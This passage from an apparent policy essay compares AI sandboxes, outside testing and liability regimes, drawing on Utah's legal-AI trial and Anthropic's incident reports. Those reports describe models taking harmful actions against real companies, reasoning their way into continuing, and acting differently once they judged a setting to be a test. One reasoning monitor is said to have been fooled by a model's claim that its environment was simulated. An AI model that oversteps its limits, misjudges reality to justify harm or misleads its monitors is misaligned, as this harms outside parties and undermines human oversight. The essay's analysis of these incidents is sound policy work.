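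This condition also requires that any harm can be repaired. Insurance can compensate a tenant for some losses, and a company can replace stolen passwords, but it can't take back stolen data. Amodei's list of dangers includes biological weapons, and no payment would repair the damage from an attack with one. Tests for that danger have to take place before release, without real victims.

### People notice harm and find its cause

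Anthropic found the first three incidents on 24 July 2026, although the earliest dated from April. The two affected organizations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Its first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a group that also had internet access. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in that group. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and its first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review. This search found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

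AI has an advantage over a human adviser because a company can keep every conversation and search all of them for a newly discovered mistake. If Utah had required companies to do this, an office that learned of one mishandled lease could have found every other tenant with the same problem. But the records are useful only if someone looks at them, and Anthropic looked closely because another company had reported a failure.

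The cause was harder to establish. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour, but it later found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When the company retested Mythos 5 from points within the incident, adding clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took harmful actions until the evidence was unambiguous. An investigation of the model's training found no definitive root cause.

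Automated monitoring also only partly solved the problem. Anthropic's new system for blocking actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour when the company tested it on these cases. But another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's statement that everything was simulated. A regulator who relied on a program's explanation of its own advice could make the same mistake.

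### The company sells the system it tested

The models in Anthropic's tests lacked safeguards that its public products include, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them. Anthropic later found that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. The tests therefore overstated the danger of the finished product, but they were still a good guide to what might happen if its safeguards failed.

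The opposite error, treating a changed service as if it had been tested, is more likely with a legal service. If a lawyer checks every answer during the first stage and the provider then removes the lawyer, it is selling a service it has not tested. The same is true if it changes the model, the instructions or the legal database. A small provider may not know when its supplier has updated the underlying model. A regulator could require the provider to use a fixed version during each stage and report any change before clients receive it.

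Another weakness of laboratory tests is that a model may behave differently when it treats a situation as a test. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models did so in roughly 30%. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the results imply for real situations.

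The company also acknowledged that its testing before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. This is a good argument for watching a system in real use, as Utah did, as long as the regulator can contain the harm.

### Errors do not strike everyone at once

The calculation for 3,000 clean cases assumes each case is a separate test, but copies of the same program can all fail together. Opus 4.7 ran one of Anthropic's exercises four times and attacked the same real company each time.

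Suppose the 3,000 tenants in the final stage had only 150 kinds of lease, and the program handled each kind either always correctly or always wrongly. The trial would then amount to 150 tests. If those leases were a random sample of the kinds in use, the upper limit on the share that the program mishandled would be about 2% rather than 0.1%. A regulator could learn more from fewer tenants by choosing cases with different leases, languages and court deadlines.

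Conversely, one run may turn out well by luck. In July, Anthropic was encouraged that an unreleased research model had stopped its attack after recognizing that its target was real. When the company later reran the test from several points, the model kept attacking in most of the new runs. A regulator should therefore repeat the same case several times, which is easy with software but impossible with a real tenant.

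Companies can also stage updates. A company that first gives a new version to 1% of its clients can go back to the old one if something goes wrong, while updating every client at once exposes all of them to any new fault on the same day.

### The results decide who continues

A provider could not earn a permanent licence through a trial in Utah, however well the trial went. Developers of advanced AI disagree about how binding test results should be. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compared two proposals published eight days apart. The outside evaluator could not block a model's release under OpenAI's proposal, while the government could block or reverse a release under Anthropic's. The institute also found that policymakers would have to create much of what OpenAI's plan depends on, including threshold definitions and organizations able to do the assessments.

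A test that can't stop a release can still help buyers and embarrass the company. But a company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong reason to release it anyway. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself, and observes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good reason for someone else to set the standards and judge the results, though it doesn't make Anthropic's proposals wrong.

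Government has its own conflict of interest. Allen warns that regulators who work closely with a few chosen companies may start to see things as those companies do, and an agency that has advertised its sandbox as a success will be reluctant to report a failure. Amodei wants the power to block releases limited to specified dangers and protected against political favouritism. The most practical protection is to publish the stopping rule and the name of whoever will apply it before the first case. Anthropic's change of mind about its incidents also supports outside review. The company has since given METR, an independent AI evaluator, wide access to its records and staff for a separate investigation.

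### What financial sandboxes have shown

Financial sandboxes have existed for a decade and should provide better evidence than a handful of AI trials, but the best studies of them measure the effects on firms, not on customers. According to Ahern, the idea came from Britain's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials of medicines, which measure the effects on patients.

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) found in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* that entering the British sandbox raised the capital a firm attracted by 15% and its probability of attracting any by 50%. The firms also survived longer and obtained more patents. The 2020 working paper of the same title compares them with a large group of similar firms that did not join, which is a stronger design than anything in Utah's evaluation. The study is good evidence that a sandbox can help start-ups, but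 it does not show that they treat customers well, because a lender could raise more money and patent its software while treating borrowers badly.

The regulator's own 2017 review was not much more informative about customers. Allen points out that three of its four main claims concerned benefits to the companies, such as reaching the market sooner. The fourth was about consumer protection, and the regulator supported it partly by noting that it had helped firms design safeguards, which does not show that the safeguards worked. Ahern adds that policymakers in different countries have reported mixed results on competition, and that sandboxes use a lot of staff time to help a few firms.

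### Does a sandbox lend the state's endorsement?

The extra capital might reflect the state's reputation as much as the firms' quality. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) quote a report by the consultancy Deloitte in which firms said acceptance into the sandbox had increased their credibility with investors and customers, even though the British regulator insisted that it did not "pick winners". Allen notes that Cornelli and colleagues could not rule out that acceptance acted as a "stamp of approval".

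Small, young firms gained the most, and new and foreign investors became more common. Such investors know little about a firm, so they might value either the information that a regulated trial produces or the mere fact that a regulator admitted the firm. The results fit both explanations. But firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less, which suggests that the regulator's guidance was part of the benefit.

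An apparent endorsement is more dangerous for clients than for investors, who can at least ask to see a company's accounts. Utah's badge read "Authorized Legal Services Entity". It was partly meant to protect clients, since it also had to show them how to complain, but a tenant could easily have taken "authorized" to mean that the court had checked the advice. The court was right to retire it. A notice such as "Lawyers reviewed 300 eviction cases handled by this version and found two serious errors" would be much harder to mistake for general approval. Clients could also see from it that nobody had tested the program on immigration cases.

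### The case for precaution

Allen, a critic of AI sandboxes, argues that regulators should ask whether a sandbox is appropriate at all before they discuss its design. In her view, waiving a protective rule exposes people to a known risk for an unproven public benefit. She also argues that the companies that volunteer are not typical, so the regulator may learn little about the rest of the market. Many countries were surprised by what their financial sandboxes cost to run. Allen thinks it would be "foolhardy to rush headlong" into waiving legal protections for generative AI.

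Models have become far more capable since Allen wrote in 2025 that simply scaling up generative AI would not solve its limitations, which weakens that part of her argument. But her case for keeping protective rules doesn't depend on AI staying weak, because more capable models can also do more damage. A better reply is that sandboxes suspend different kinds of rules. Suspending a law against deceptive lending removes a protection from borrowers, while suspending the ban on unlicensed legal advice may give a tenant help for the first time. Her objection is therefore stronger for financial sandboxes than for Utah's.

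Some people go further and want to pause the development of advanced AI. The best argument for a pause is that a trial is useless if the first serious failure could be irreversible. Amodei rejects a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the optimistic part of this case more than he argues for it. In his June essay, however, Amodei accepted that AI might come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments might then need harsher measures than testing. The two sides disagree partly about when that point will come and how anyone would recognize it in time.

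### The case for outside testing

Amodei's June essay proposes regulating AI along the lines of aviation. An independent body would test powerful AI models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would also require developers to publish their findings and answer to an agency with authority to act on those findings.

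In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In his November essay, he proposed placing evaluators inside companies with much the same access as employees, and setting speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

This plan would fix two of the main weaknesses of Utah's sandbox, because companies could not avoid the tests and the results could stop a release. But it is mostly a system of tests before release. The elements Amodei lists in June do not limit how many people may use a model once it has passed, so many people could be exposed to problems that appear only in ordinary use before anyone found them. They also leave out everyday harm. A chatbot could pass all four tests and still give thousands of tenants the wrong defence. A legal regulator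 would need its own trial to detect such errors, though it could leave the national body to test whether the model helps to build weapons.

### The case for open release with liability

The alternative, which Bednarz and Byram include among several options, is to let companies sell their products and make them pay for any harm they cause. Injured users could sue for negligence, false advertising or a defective product. Through these cases, courts would gradually establish how careful a provider of legal AI has to be. Regulators could also require every provider to carry insurance against errors.

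This approach has advantages over a sandbox. A useful service reaches people immediately, and no official has to understand every new model before it goes on sale. Liability also applies to companies of all sizes, whereas a sandbox supervises only those that join. If a company had failed, its insurer would still be able to pay an injured tenant. Bednarz and Byram note that a provider can currently insure itself against product claims but not against a claim that it practised law without a licence. A clear rule making the service lawful would therefore make it easier to insure.

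Bednarz and Byram acknowledge the main objection, that many people can't afford to sue. Others would never know they had been harmed. Very large losses are also a problem, because a company can't pay more than it and its insurer have.

An insurer could make up for some of this by demanding evidence before it sold a policy. It might charge less for a program that had passed 3,000 reviewed cases, or refuse to cover a new version until the company had repeated the test. The company would have a financial reason to run a staged trial even where the law allowed open release. But the insurer would still see only the harm that led to claims, so someone would have to keep reading clients' files after the product went on sale.
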